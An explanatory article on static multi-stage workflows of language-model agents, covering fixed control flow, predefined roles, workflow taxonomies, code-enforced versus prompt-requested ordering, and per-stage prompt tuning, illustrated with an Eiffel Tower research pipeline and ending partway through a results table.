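# Static multi-stage workflows of language-model agents: fixed control flow, predefined roles and their limits

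## What a pipeline of language-model agents is

A static multi-stage workflow, which engineers often call a pipeline, is a computer system that passes a task through several language-model agents whose roles and order are fixed in advance. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they take in text and produce more text. In a pipeline, one agent might turn a user's question into search terms, another might check the search results, and another might write the reply. The agents don't choose which one works next, because the designer has already set the order for every question, usually in ordinary program code.

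Research systems of this sort appeared in 2023, and by the end of 2024 engineers were describing them as common in commercial products. Much of the argument about them concerns the fixed order of their steps. A pipeline has no obvious way to rearrange those steps when a task turns out differently than the designer expected, or when someone tries to mislead the system.

### Calls, context and tools

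The basic operation is a call, in which a program sends text to a language model and the model returns a continuation, generated one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text sent consists of an instruction, or prompt, such as "translate the following paragraph into French", and the material to work on.

Everything the model can refer to while it writes has to fit in its context window. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* includes the response in progress in the window, and compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the far larger body of text used in training. Nothing carries over automatically from one call to the next, so if a second call needs the result of the first, a program has to copy that result into the second call's text.

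Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) reports that a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot. It attributes the effect partly to the architecture, in which every token can attend to every other, so that n tokens make n² pairwise relationships, and partly to training data in which short texts outnumber long ones. The decline is gradual, and steeper in some models than in others. It is one reason to split a long job into separate calls, each given only the context it needs.

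A model on its own only produces text, and a tool lets that text have effects. The developer describes a function to the model, such as a web search that takes a query, and specifies a format for requesting it. When the model's response contains a request in that format, the surrounding program runs the function and puts the result into the context of the next call. Because the program runs the search, it can also refuse the request. Small details of a tool's design can affect how reliably the model uses it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) describes a coding system whose model made mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of the main folder. The mistakes stopped when the tool was changed to require full paths.

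In research, an agent is commonly a language model that is given an instruction, some context and possibly tools, and called to do part of a task. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of workflow design, describes an agent by four items: its instruction, its context, its tools, and the model with its decoding settings, which control how it picks each next token. The underlying model is called the agent's backbone model. Two agents can share a backbone and differ only in their instructions, so the same model can write a text in one call and review it in another. An agent's role is what its instruction, tools and place in the workflow together assign it to do.

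The orchestrator is the code or agent that calls the other agents and collects their outputs. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming assistant, the two kinds of orchestrator differ in where the plan is kept. A static pipeline normally uses a script, which contains the loops and branches and stores the intermediate results. A model instead decides turn by turn which agent to start, and every result goes into its own context window. Anthropic's Claude Research feature works in this second way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent analyzes the request, devises a strategy and launches sub-agents that search in parallel.

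### One question through four stages

*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes a typical pipeline that generates queries, retrieves outside information, validates it and summarizes the result. Each of these steps is a stage, and either an agent or ordinary code may carry it out.

The script first calls the query writer, an agent instructed to turn a question into three short web searches. Its context window holds that instruction and the question, and it has no tools. It returns a list: "Eiffel Tower height meters", "Eiffel Tower height with antenna", "Eiffel Tower official height".

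Retrieval needs no agent. The script sends the three queries to a search engine and collects the text of the top results, with each page's address and date. Suppose it gets three pages. A travel guide from 2019 gives the tower's height as 324 meters. A recent page from the tower's operator gives 330 meters, because workers added a new antenna in 2022. The third page is about the half-size replica in Las Vegas, which is about 165 meters tall.

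The script now calls the validator with the original question, the three pages, and an instruction to keep only findings that answer the question and that a page supports. The validator is the first agent in the pipeline to read text written by outsiders. It rejects the Las Vegas figure, which is for a different tower, and the 2019 figure, which predates the antenna. It returns one finding, 330 meters, with the operator's page as the source. Passing one stage's output to the next is called a handoff, and a check at that point, like this one, is called a verification gate.

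The summarizer runs last. It receives the question and the accepted finding, but not the travel guide or the page about the replica. It returns a sentence, "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall, including its antenna," and a link. The script shows the sentence to the user and stops.

The control flow is the set of rules that decide which stage runs next and when the work ends. In this pipeline, each stage runs once, in a fixed order. If all three pages had been about Las Vegas, the validator could have rejected all of them, but it could not have started a new search because the script has no step for that. The summarizer would have received an empty list and still produced some text.

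Anthropic's Claude Code includes a more elaborate version of this example, a built-in research command. According to Anthropic, the command runs web searches from several angles, fetches and cross-checks the sources, and writes a report with citations, leaving out claims that fail the cross-check. If a rate limit or technical error prevents the checking agents from examining a claim, the report lists it as unverified rather than refuted. The validator in the Eiffel Tower example has no "unverified" verdict, so the summarizer would receive the same result whether the validator had failed to read a page or had read and rejected it.

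### From software companies to workflows

The best-known early pipelines imitated software companies. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, July 2023) borrowed the waterfall model, a traditional way of running projects in which each phase finishes before the next begins. It divided the work into design, coding and testing, and split coding and testing further into subtasks such as code review. In each subtask two agents talk, one giving instructions and the other proposing solutions, until they agree or reach a limit on the number of turns. Only the solution goes on to the next phase, partly because the models of the time could not fit the full conversation history in their context windows, and partly to avoid overwhelming later agents with it.

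A month later, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, replaced the conversation between agents with structured documents. The system's five roles come from the standard operating procedures of human firms. A product manager writes a requirements document, which an architect turns into file lists and interface definitions. A project manager distributes the resulting tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer writes test cases. Hong and colleagues compared free chat between agents to the game of telephone, in which a message degrades as it is passed along, so they made each role fill in a set format. Agents post their documents to a shared pool, and each starts work only once the documents it depends on have arrived.

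Hong and colleagues deliberately made the procedure rigid to try to stop what they called cascading hallucinations, the errors that accumulate when one model's invention becomes the next model's input. Later researchers treated this procedure as something to improve on. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) uses the original 2023 release of MetaGPT as a baseline because it follows the fixed procedure so faithfully. The paper also reports that each role worked from the previous role's output instead of the shared task environment, so files accumulated where the architect's early design had put them, which was not always where the task required them.

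By late 2024 the word "agent" had no settled meaning. In *Building effective agents*, a blog entry about the Anthropic post of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who used the term assumed everyone else shared their definition. He praised Schluntz and Zhang for stating a definition and sticking to it. They divided what they called agentic systems into workflows, in which models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths", and agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. This sense of "agent" is narrower than the usual one in research. By Anthropic's definition, the query writer, the validator and the summarizer are model calls inside a workflow, not agents. Li and Zhu, like most who write about multi-agent systems, count them as agents, and this wider sense is more convenient for discussing pipelines.

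Anthropic recommended workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and self-directing agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee how many steps the work will take, though agents cost more and their errors can compound. Schluntz and Zhang thought a single well-prepared call is enough for many applications. They described five workflow patterns. The Eiffel Tower pipeline is an example of the simplest, prompt chaining, in which each call works on the output of the one before, with optional checks in between. Chaining takes longer than a single call but gives each call an easier task. The line between workflows and agents is not always clear. In one of the five patterns, a central model decides how to divide the task and delegates the pieces, yet Schluntz and Zhang listed it as a workflow.

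The distinction between workflows and agents has since become harder to draw. In Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria introduced a Claude Code feature in which the model writes an orchestration script for the task at hand, and the software then runs it. They argued that static workflows have to be generic because they are meant to cover every case. The new scripts are predefined code paths by the time they run, but the model writes them only after the task arrives. In *Anthropic Agents vs Workflows*, Ganglani (2026) checked the 2024 post in November 2026 and found a note at the top saying that much of the tooling had changed, but the post still distinguished workflows from agents.

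### The claim against fixed pipelines

In a December 2025 chapter on defending computer networks, Li and Zhu place the static multi-stage workflow among four types, between a simple chatbot-like agent and a closed-loop system that reorganizes itself as it runs. They criticize static pipelines, but they also write that a pipeline is more modular, easier to interpret and better at the task than a single agent.

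Li and Zhu object that the designer has fixed both the control flow and the roles, so the agents cannot skip a stage, revisit an earlier decision, hand authority to one another or add an unplanned subtask. If an assumption from an earlier stage proves false, or conditions change at a later one, the workflow cannot correct itself and a human has to step in. They conclude that static workflows work well on structured, predictable tasks but poorly in fields such as cybersecurity and strategic planning, where deception is normal.

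In the Eiffel Tower example, a false assumption could arise innocently if the search engine returned only results about the Las Vegas replica. In a case of manipulation, someone would publish a page with a false height, make it look like the operator's own, and revise it until the validator accepted it. The pipeline would run the same four stages each time.

This account is plausible, but Li and Zhu offer it as a classification. They report no experiment comparing a static pipeline with a single agent or with a system that can reorganize, and they cite none at this point. The advantages and weaknesses are also separate claims, because pipelines might fail under attack even if they were never better than a single agent.

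The wording on self-correction is probably too strong. MetaGPT is about as fixed as a pipeline can be, yet its engineer agent tests the code it has written and, if a test fails, repairs the code and tries again, up to three times, without human help. Hong and colleagues credit this loop with a gain of 5.4 percentage points on MBPP, a standard set of short Python exercises. But the loop was designed in advance and catches only the errors its designers planned for, which are test failures. If the requirements document misstates what the customer wants, the resulting code can still pass every test.

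## What counts as fixed control flow

Whether Li and Zhu are right to criticize static pipelines depends on how much a pipeline can vary and still count as static. For example, a script that repeats a failed search runs more steps on some questions than on others, even though its designer wrote every step. Yue and colleagues' definition settles most such cases. They treat a workflow as a graph in which each node performs one action, such as calling a model or running a search, and each edge carries data or control from one node to another.

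### Template, realized graph and trace

The reusable design is called the template, and Yue and colleagues write it as a tuple of five parts:

G = (V, E, Φ, Σ, A)

V is the set of nodes and E the set of directed edges between them. Φ contains each node's settings, such as its prompt, tools and backbone model. Σ is the scheduling policy, which determines which node runs next. A is the set of changes the system may make to the graph for a particular task, such as switching on an optional node or adding an edge.

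In the Eiffel Tower pipeline, V contains the query writer, the search, the validator and the summarizer, and E links them in that order. Φ includes the instruction to write three short queries. Σ runs each node once and stops after the summarizer. A is empty because the script cannot change the graph.

The realized graph is the structure the system uses for one task, and in this pipeline it is always the whole template. The execution trace is the record of what happened, which here consists of the three queries, the pages that came back, the two figures the validator rejected, and the cost. Formally, it is a sequence of tuples (sₜ, aₜ, oₜ, cₜ) giving the state, action, observation and cost at each step t. If the search engine returns three pages about Las Vegas, the trace changes but the realized graph stays the same.

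A static workflow can also have different realized graphs for different tasks. Suppose the designer adds a branch that sends questions needing no search straight to the summarizer. A request to convert 330 meters into feet would then use only part of the template. Yue and colleagues still call this workflow static, because the template already contains the branch and the condition for taking it. They call a workflow dynamic if the system constructs, selects or edits some of its structure after the task arrives.

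A program can also design a static workflow. AFlow, one of the systems in the survey, uses tree search to test many candidate workflows and keeps a good one. The resulting workflow is static because the search ends before deployment.

### When the structure is decided and how far it can vary

Yue and colleagues add two scales for borderline cases. Graph determination time is the moment at which the structure becomes settled: offline, before execution or during execution. Graph plasticity mode is how far the structure can vary once the system is in use. It has four values: none, select, generate and edit. The Eiffel Tower pipeline could take any of these forms:

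| Structure settled | Variation | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | None | Runs the same four stages for every question |
| Before execution | Select | Rates the question as easy and switches off the validator |
| Before execution | Generate | Has a model write a new list of stages for this question, then runs them |
| During execution | Edit | Sees three pages about Las Vegas and adds a stage that searches the operator's website |

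The scales allow twelve combinations, but the survey's main tables use only these four, plus one hybrid system that drafts a plan before execution and revises it later. Every static method in those tables is offline with no variation.

### Retries, routers and random choices

A retry written in advance is static. Yue and colleagues give nearly the same example, a branch that repeats a failed retrieval once, and MetaGPT's three attempts at repairing code are also static. The presence of a loop is therefore a poor test of whether a workflow is static. The blog post *Workflow vs. Agent* makes the same point and proposes asking who controls the next action while the system is running.

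Whether control flow is fixed is less clear when a model's judgment triggers a retry. Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, use a stricter standard than Yue and colleagues. In their fixed pipeline, which translates COBOL programs into Python, the model never picks a tool, starts a retry or ends the run. Branches depend only on checks that ordinary code can make, such as whether a file has changed. By this standard, a validator whose verdict can start a new search has some control over the flow, because its output is sampled and may differ between two runs on the same pages. But the model still influences the branches in Lwin and Kumar's system, since whether a file has changed depends on what the model wrote.

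A router sorts incoming tasks and sends each to one of several prepared branches. For example, a customer service system might separate refund requests from technical questions. Anthropic counts routing as a workflow whether a language model or a conventional classifier does the sorting. Routing is also static by Yue and colleagues' definition, as long as the template contains every branch.

The definition fits less well if the router runs repeatedly. Suppose that after each stage, a model chooses which of the four stages to run next. The template contains every stage and connection, so the system is static on a literal reading. Yet a run of ten steps could take 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different paths, and in practice the model is directing the work. A router that chooses once among three branches allows only three paths, and a designer can test each of them. Fixity is a matter of degree here,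 and no particular number of paths separates the two cases, but a workflow with so many possible paths is better described as dynamic.

A script that tosses a coin to pick one of two search engines is static, because its template contains both options and the rule for choosing between them. Lwin and Kumar would exclude it, since they want identical inputs to produce identical sequences of tool calls, but that is determinism, a separate property. The coin toss makes the pipeline harder to predict but doesn't help it adapt, because the odds are the same whatever the search returns.

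### Pruning, planning and open-ended stages

Some systems start with a large fixed graph and remove parts of it for each task. Adaptive Graph Pruning, for example, starts with a group of agents that can all communicate with one another, then uses a trained model to drop the agents and links that the task doesn't seem to need. Yue and colleagues call this dynamic, though in its lightest form. Six agents have 15 possible links, which allow 2¹⁵, or 32,768, patterns of communication, too many to write out as separate branches.

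Pruning and routing are hard to distinguish in principle, because both use a rule to select part of a structure, and both the rule and the structure are fixed before deployment. The survey's labels are not entirely consistent here. It lists QualityFlow, a program-writing system, as one that edits its structure during execution, but describes it as a "fixed scaffold" in which a quality checker decides whether to submit the code, clarify the problem or revert to an earlier version. If the designer wrote all those options in advance, the system would be static under the survey's definition.

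Pruning is conventionally classed as dynamic, but it shares the main limitation of a static workflow. Yue and colleagues point out that it cannot add a verifier or tool that was missing from the larger graph.

Sources disagree more about plans written anew for each request. Yue and colleagues classify such a plan as dynamic because each task gets its own graph, even if the model that writes the plans finished its training long before. *DyFlow* (2025) presents a system that revises its plan as it runs, and criticizes automated design methods whose workflow "remains fixed during execution". *Workflow vs. Agent* similarly calls a plan written for a single request a workflow written by AI, unless the system can revise it midway.

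The two sides differ because they consider different periods. The plan changes from one task to the next but stays fixed within a task, so it can take account of anything in the question but can't adapt to unexpected search results. The orchestration scripts that Claude Code writes for individual tasks fit this description if nothing rewrites them during the run. Security designs known as plan-then-execute depend on the plan staying fixed.

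In the remaining structural case, one stage of a fixed sequence is an open-ended agent. The Eiffel Tower script could replace its single search with an agent that searches, reads and searches again until it decides to stop. This doesn't fit Yue and colleagues' graph very well, because they describe nodes as performing atomic actions. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) recommends this arrangement. Code determines when and where to call the model, "but not how it operates". *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests running a task such as looking for security flaws as a bounded loop. The program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks, and the model makes the decision at each step.

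A workflow with fixed stages can still include one stage in which an agent chooses its own steps. The more of the work that happens in that stage, the less informative it is to call the workflow static. If an agent does the whole job and a second stage only formats the answer, the label is accurate but almost useless. In the reverse arrangement, a self-directing agent calls a fixed procedure, such as one for booking a flight, as one of its tools.

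### An order enforced by code and an order requested in text

A designer could also replace the script with a single agent that has a search tool and the instruction "first write queries, then search, then check the results, then summarize". In Yue and colleagues' tuple, this instruction is part of a prompt, so it belongs to Φ, the node settings. The template has no edges between the stages and no schedule that runs them, so the model may or may not follow the order.

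Qi and colleagues argue that this difference matters more than the quality of the prompt or the model. A loop in a program runs exactly as many times as its code specifies, whereas a model that manages its own loop samples each decision from a probability distribution. In their example, a model in charge of fetching and summarizing eight web pages might fetch one page twice, forget another or stop early. If each of 50 decisions is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 will be right in about 61% of runs. The success rate is higher if the model can notice and repair mistakes, but even then nothing guarantees that every step runs.

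In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), Zhang, Kweon and Han measured the effect of moving the rules from text into code. A simulated user gave an agent a purchasing project with ten steps, some of which depended on others. Over 44 turns, the user asked for steps out of order, canceled one step and sometimes mentioned steps that were already complete. An episode succeeded only if the agent carried out every permitted request exactly once and did nothing else.

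The researchers kept the rules and the model the same and varied how the agent received the state of the project. With only the plan and the conversation, the open model Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of 128 episodes. An accurate checklist, updated every turn, raised this to 55%. Success rose to 84% when a program reported each turn whether the requested step was allowed, and to 98% when the program also refused forbidden actions. In one episode the model wrote that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step.

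Those figures are for the model without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, they were 80%, 80%, 88% and 95%, so much of the gap reflects the model's capability. The 98% is also partly a result of the design, because a program that remembers nothing and attempts every request would score at least 99% behind the same gate.

Enforcement lowered performance when the code identified the situation incorrectly. After another model reworded the users' requests, the gate sometimes matched a request to the wrong step, and success fell from 100% to 78% on a shared set of episodes. In another benchmark, where the agent had to recognize from free text that a task was due, a smaller Qwen model scored 55% with its choices enforced and 63% with the transcript alone.

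The gate is also weaker than a pipeline in that it can refuse an action but cannot make the model take one, whereas a script calls each stage itself. *COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) tests a system closer to a pipeline, which converts written procedures, such as an airline's booking policy, into a graph. A controller then shows the agent one node at a time and advances only when the result passes a check. Across 25 combinations of agent and model, each tried on 120 cases, the share of runs that failed by taking a wrong path fell from 12.93% to 5.60%, and the share that failed by carrying out a correct step badly fell from 38.10% to 17.00%. One of the five models under test classified the failures, so the exact split is uncertain.

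In a smaller comparison of 85 cases, most of the gain seems to have come from having the program choose the path. The success rate was 42.35% when the program hid actions whose preconditions were unmet and let the agent choose among the rest. It was 70.59% when the program chose the path, and 74.12% when the program also checked each step. Wang and colleagues treat these numbers as only indicative because the variants came from two versions of their software.

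On airline tasks, however, success fell by 4 percentage points. One task required the agent to cancel every reservation that met certain conditions, but the graph that the code enforced had no explicit loop for going through several reservations, and the system often stopped after the first. Performance on that task fell in 24 of the 25 combinations.

Enforcement mostly prevents skipped steps rather than steps taken out of order. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether agents comply with procedures, classified only 2% of failed checks as pure ordering violations, in which an agent called the right tools in the wrong sequence. Far more often, an agent left out a step, typically a lookup it should have made before changing a record. A model given the Eiffel Tower instructions is therefore more likely to skip the validation than to summarize before searching. A script that always calls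 the validator prevents that omission, but the validation itself can still be careless.

An enforced sequence doesn't necessarily produce better results. Lwin and Kumar gave three models the same prompts and tools and changed only whether code or the model controlled the run. The share of test cases with correct output was nearly identical, at 96.1% to 96.9% under code and 95.8% to 96.4% under the model. Runs controlled by code used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. Models in control more often produced a translated program that passed every test, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Lwin and Kumar emphasize that the fixed pipeline had better worst-case accuracy, but that advantage was at most one point. The most likely explanation for the models' higher pass rate is that a model in control can keep working on a translation that still fails a test, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

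Papers don't always apply this distinction consistently. Qi and colleagues list MetaGPT among the frameworks in which a model decides the control flow, while *DyFlow* uses it as a standard example of a static workflow. *DyFlow*'s classification is better supported. MetaGPT puts much of its procedure into prompts, but its software makes each role wait for the documents it depends on.

### Li and Zhu's four types

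Li and Zhu sort workflows differently, into four types. The simplest is the agent in the loop, essentially a chatbot with tools that answers a person's requests and keeps little memory between them. The second is the static multi-stage workflow, which they criticize. In the third, the decentralized sequential workflow, several agents also work in stages, but each interprets its own input, uses its own tools and shares decision-making authority. In the fourth, the dynamic closed-loop workflow, the order of work emerges from continual interaction among the agents, their tools and the environment, and agents can change plans and roles as they work.

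The static and decentralized types are not clearly distinct. Both consist of specialized agents that pass results along a sequence. Li and Zhu credit both with modularity and even describe the decentralized type as a pipeline. The decentralized type differs in lacking central orchestration, but this concerns where decisions are made, not whether the order can change. MetaGPT seems to belong to both types, since its procedure is fixed and its agents coordinate through a shared pool of documents. The types would be distinct if agents in a decentralized workflow could choose who receives their output, but Li and Zhu don't specify this. They later associate static and sequential workflows with different kinds of games, so they evidently intend a difference.

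Under Yue and colleagues' definition, a decentralized workflow with a fixed order of handoffs is static. The important boundary in Li and Zhu's scheme separates these two types from the closed-loop type.

Their claim that agents in a static workflow cannot "revisit earlier decisions" is also too broad. Suppose the designer of the Eiffel Tower pipeline adds a rule that if the validator rejects every page, the pages go back to the query writer for a new search, at most twice. The query writer then receives the pages about the replica in Las Vegas and can add "Paris" to its next searches. It has revisited an earlier decision, but the workflow is still static because the template contained the loop before the question arrived. Li and Zhu also rule out skipping stages, but a branch written into the template can do that too.

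They may mean only that the agents cannot do these things on their own initiative, which is true. Like MetaGPT's repair loop, the new rule handles only the failure its designer planned for. It doesn't help when the validator accepts a convincing false page, because then nothing triggers the loop. The pipeline also cannot add a kind of work that the template lacks, such as phoning the tower's operator, unless one of its stages is an open-ended agent with the tools to do so.

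## Predefined roles, handoffs and modularity

Li and Zhu list modularity as one advantage of a static pipeline over a single agent. Whether a pipeline is modular depends on how its designer divides the work into roles and what each handoff carries.

### What a role consists of

Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, write each agent as a tuple of three parts:

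nᵢ = (bᵢ, pᵢ, τᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the backbone model, pᵢ the instruction and τᵢ the set of tools. The edges of the workflow graph record the agent's position separately. In the Eiffel Tower pipeline, the validator has a language model, an instruction to keep only supported findings, and no tools. If the designer moved it after the summarizer, its tuple would stay the same, but it would check a finished sentence instead of deciding which findings the summarizer receives. Yue and colleagues also include context in their description of an agent. The tuple here omits it because an agent's context depends mostly on its position.

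*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, contrasts roles fixed in advance with dynamic allocation, in which the system assigns roles during a run. ChatDev's programmer and reviewer roles are fixed. According to the survey, agents in AutoAgents choose roles from a pool to suit the task, and AgentVerse can add agents during a run. Such a system could add a translator if, for example, every useful page about the Eiffel Tower were in French.

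According to the survey, fixed roles reduce ambiguity and coordination work but adapt poorly when requirements change, while agents with changing roles have to track the task and what the other agents are doing. The survey's evidence for this is examples of systems, not a measured comparison.

Fixed roles don't imply a fixed order, since a manager model could call the same agents in any sequence. Roles can also vary from task to task within a fixed order. For example, a template might include "You are an expert in" followed by a blank, which the script fills in from the question. This workflow is still static by Yue and colleagues' definition, because only a node's settings change.

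### Replacing and testing a single stage

A workflow is modular to the extent that someone can inspect, test, tune or replace one stage without redesigning the rest. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) formally describes each stage as having a prompt, model weights, an input schema and an output schema. The schemas specify the fields the stage receives and returns. The validator, for instance, receives a question and a list of pages, and returns a list of findings with their sources. Another model, a person or ordinary code could replace it as long as the fields stayed the same.

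Will Larson describes a replacement of this kind in *Building an internal agent*, a series of blog posts about work at the company Imprint. A model read the last ten messages in a chat channel, looked up any code changes they linked to, and added an emoji to those that engineers had already merged. Sometimes it also marked changes that were still waiting for review, and colleagues then ignored those changes. Larson's team added the option of having a Python script coordinate the workflow instead, using the same tools and triggers and calling a model only where needed. The team still starts every workflow with a model coordinating it, and rewrites those that prove too slow or unreliable as scripts.

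The underlying model is often the most valuable part of a workflow to replace. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in workflows with a fixed number of stages. Choosing a model for each stage gave better results than using one model throughout or tuning only the prompts. *Optimas* (2025) also warns that even a perfect prompt may not make up for a badly chosen model.

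The script can save every handoff, so handoffs are easy to inspect. Testing a stage on its own is harder because it requires correct answers for that stage. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Design* that these are often unavailable for intermediate outputs. For example, a dataset might give the tower's height as 330 meters without listing the best searches for finding it.

### Tuning stages by trial

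Engineers train a neural network by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) explains that this doesn't work across a pipeline because its parts are not differentiable. Tuning methods therefore change the text of the prompts and measure the effect.

DSPy, a framework for programming such pipelines, uses a method called bootstrapping, which runs the whole pipeline on training questions and keeps the runs that score well. It then copies each stage's inputs and outputs from those runs into that stage's prompt as worked examples. A stage can therefore get examples without an answer key of its own, as long as the final answer can be scored. A later optimizer, MIPRO, also has a model propose several instructions for each stage, and searches for the best combination of instructions and examples.

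GEPA rewrites the instructions themselves, one stage at a time. It starts with a pool containing only the original pipeline, then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget:

1. Pick a version of the pipeline from the pool, favoring those that do best on the most validation questions.
2. Pick one stage, taking the stages in turn.
3. Run the pipeline on a small batch of questions and record what that stage received and produced.
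4. Give a model the stage's prompt, the record, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message, and ask for a better prompt.
5. Run the whole pipeline again on the same batch. If the score has improved, add the new version to the pool and score it on the validation questions.

One of the stages that Agrawal and colleagues tuned writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. Its original prompt only named the input and output fields. The tuned prompt tells the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

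Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, compared with 58.7% for MIPROv2. It also raised the average score of the smaller Qwen3 8B from 45.2% to 54.9%. GPT-4.1 Mini improved most on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, with its score rising from 38% to 69%.

Analyzing individual stages may contribute less to this gain than the method suggests. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested a much simpler procedure, which shows a model a few random examples, has it write a prompt, and keeps the prompt that scores best on validation questions. With GPT-4.1 Mini, this procedure matched GEPA's average with 55% fewer runs. GEPA was still 6 points ahead on HotpotQA, where a rewritten search stage should help most. On HoVer, another benchmark that needs several searches, the simple procedure did well once it had a larger budget.

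### Why stages are only partly independent

GEPA changes one prompt at a time but scores the whole pipeline, and it has good reason to. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*, write an agent's output as

oᵢ = fᵢ(pᵢ, q, Cᵢ)

where fᵢ is the model, q is the task and Cᵢ is the combined output of the agents that feed into agent i. Rewording an earlier agent's prompt changes Cᵢ, so agent i may behave differently even though nobody has touched its own prompt. Suppose an engineer rewrites the query writer's instruction to produce more precise searches. The results might be more relevant, yet all come from one website, leaving the validator with nothing to compare them against. The query writer has followed its instruction better and made the answer less reliable.

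MASPO searches for such cases. It scores a candidate prompt on the agent's own output, the output of the next agents and the final answer, and it revisits each agent's prompt several times as the others change. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested it on a sequential workflow of Qwen3-8B agents. Average accuracy over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming was 65.3% before tuning. Two methods that tune agents separately raised it to about 66.5%, and MASPO raised it to 70.4%. When MASPO scored prompts only on each agent's own output, accuracy was 67.8%.

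A much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote and judged the prompts in that experiment. When Qwen3-8B did both itself, accuracy fell to 67.7%, so the quality of the tuner also matters a good deal. The tuned prompts worked unchanged with other backbones. On Claude Sonnet 4 they raised the average from 77.6% to 79.7%, which is evidence that an engineer can replace the backbone and keep the prompts.

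The best prompt also depends on the topology, so MASS, a system by Zhou and colleagues, tunes both. It first tunes the prompts of small building blocks, such as a pair of agents and a third that debates their answers. It then samples combinations of these blocks, favoring the blocks that helped most, and keeps the best workflow. Finally, it tunes all of that workflow's prompts together. On the competition problems in MATH, debate was the best block in the first step, but a workflow that combined the answers of agents working in parallel did better in the second step.

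Tuning the blocks gave about 6 percentage points more than tuning a single agent, averaged over eight tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Searching for a topology added about 3 more, and the final joint tuning about 2. Most of the improvement came before the joint step, which suggests that local tuning is worthwhile even though stages affect one another. But the gain from tuning the blocks includes the benefit of having several agents in a block, so it doesn't measure the effect of tuning each agent in isolation.

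These results support limited modularity. A developer can change one stage without rewriting the others, but has to retest the whole workflow afterward.

### Several agents or one model with several instructions

Xu and colleagues call a workflow homogeneous if all its agents use the same underlying model, and observe that most published multi-agent systems are homogeneous. It isn't obvious that such a workflow has more than one agent. Xu and colleagues ask whether one model could do the same work in a single conversation, receiving each role's instruction in turn.

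Their Proposition 1 compares two programs. One makes a separate call for each agent. The other keeps a single conversation and, at every step, replaces the system message, which holds the standing instructions, with the next agent's instruction. Let hₜ be the history after step t, meaning the task and all messages and tool results so far. At each step, a routing rule chooses the next agent from the history, the model b writes a message given that agent's instruction and the history, and a tool may return a result. The proposition states that both programs produce transcripts with the same probability distribution if:

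- tools always have the same effects when given the same inputs;
- the routing rule uses only the visible history and tool outputs;
- the model's choice of each token is deterministic, or both programs use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction. Both programs start with the same task. If their histories have the same distribution up to step t − 1, the routing rule chooses each agent with the same probability in both. Both call the same model with the same instruction and history, so the next message has the same distribution, and any tool the agent uses returns the same result for the same request. The histories therefore have the same distribution after step t.

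The argument is sound, but it shows little more than that a model behaves the same way when given the same text. Requiring shared random numbers is stricter than necessary, because independent sampling would also give matching distributions. Shared random numbers are needed only to make the two transcripts match word for word.

The practical advantage of a single conversation is cost. While a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Let Lₜ be the length of the text the model reads at step t, ΔLₜ the part that is new, and genₜ the cost of writing the response. Xu and colleagues compare

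C(separate) ∝ Σ (Lₜ + genₜ)

C(single) ∝ Σ (ΔLₜ + genₜ)

If the text starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 before each later call, four separate calls process 10,000 tokens of input (1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000), while a single conversation processes 4,000.

But the proof and the saving apply to slightly different programs. The cached values for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so replacing a system message at the start of a conversation makes the rest of the cache useless. The program that Xu and colleagues ran instead adds each new instruction to the end of the conversation, as though the user had sent it. This preserves the cache, but the model reads different text from what a separate agent would, so the proof no longer guarantees the same behavior.

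### How the single conversation performed

Xu and colleagues tested the program with GPT-4o mini on workflows designed by two search methods. One was AFlow. The other was their own OneFlow, which adds a second model that reviews each design for cost and tends to produce fewer agents with longer instructions. The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
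|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

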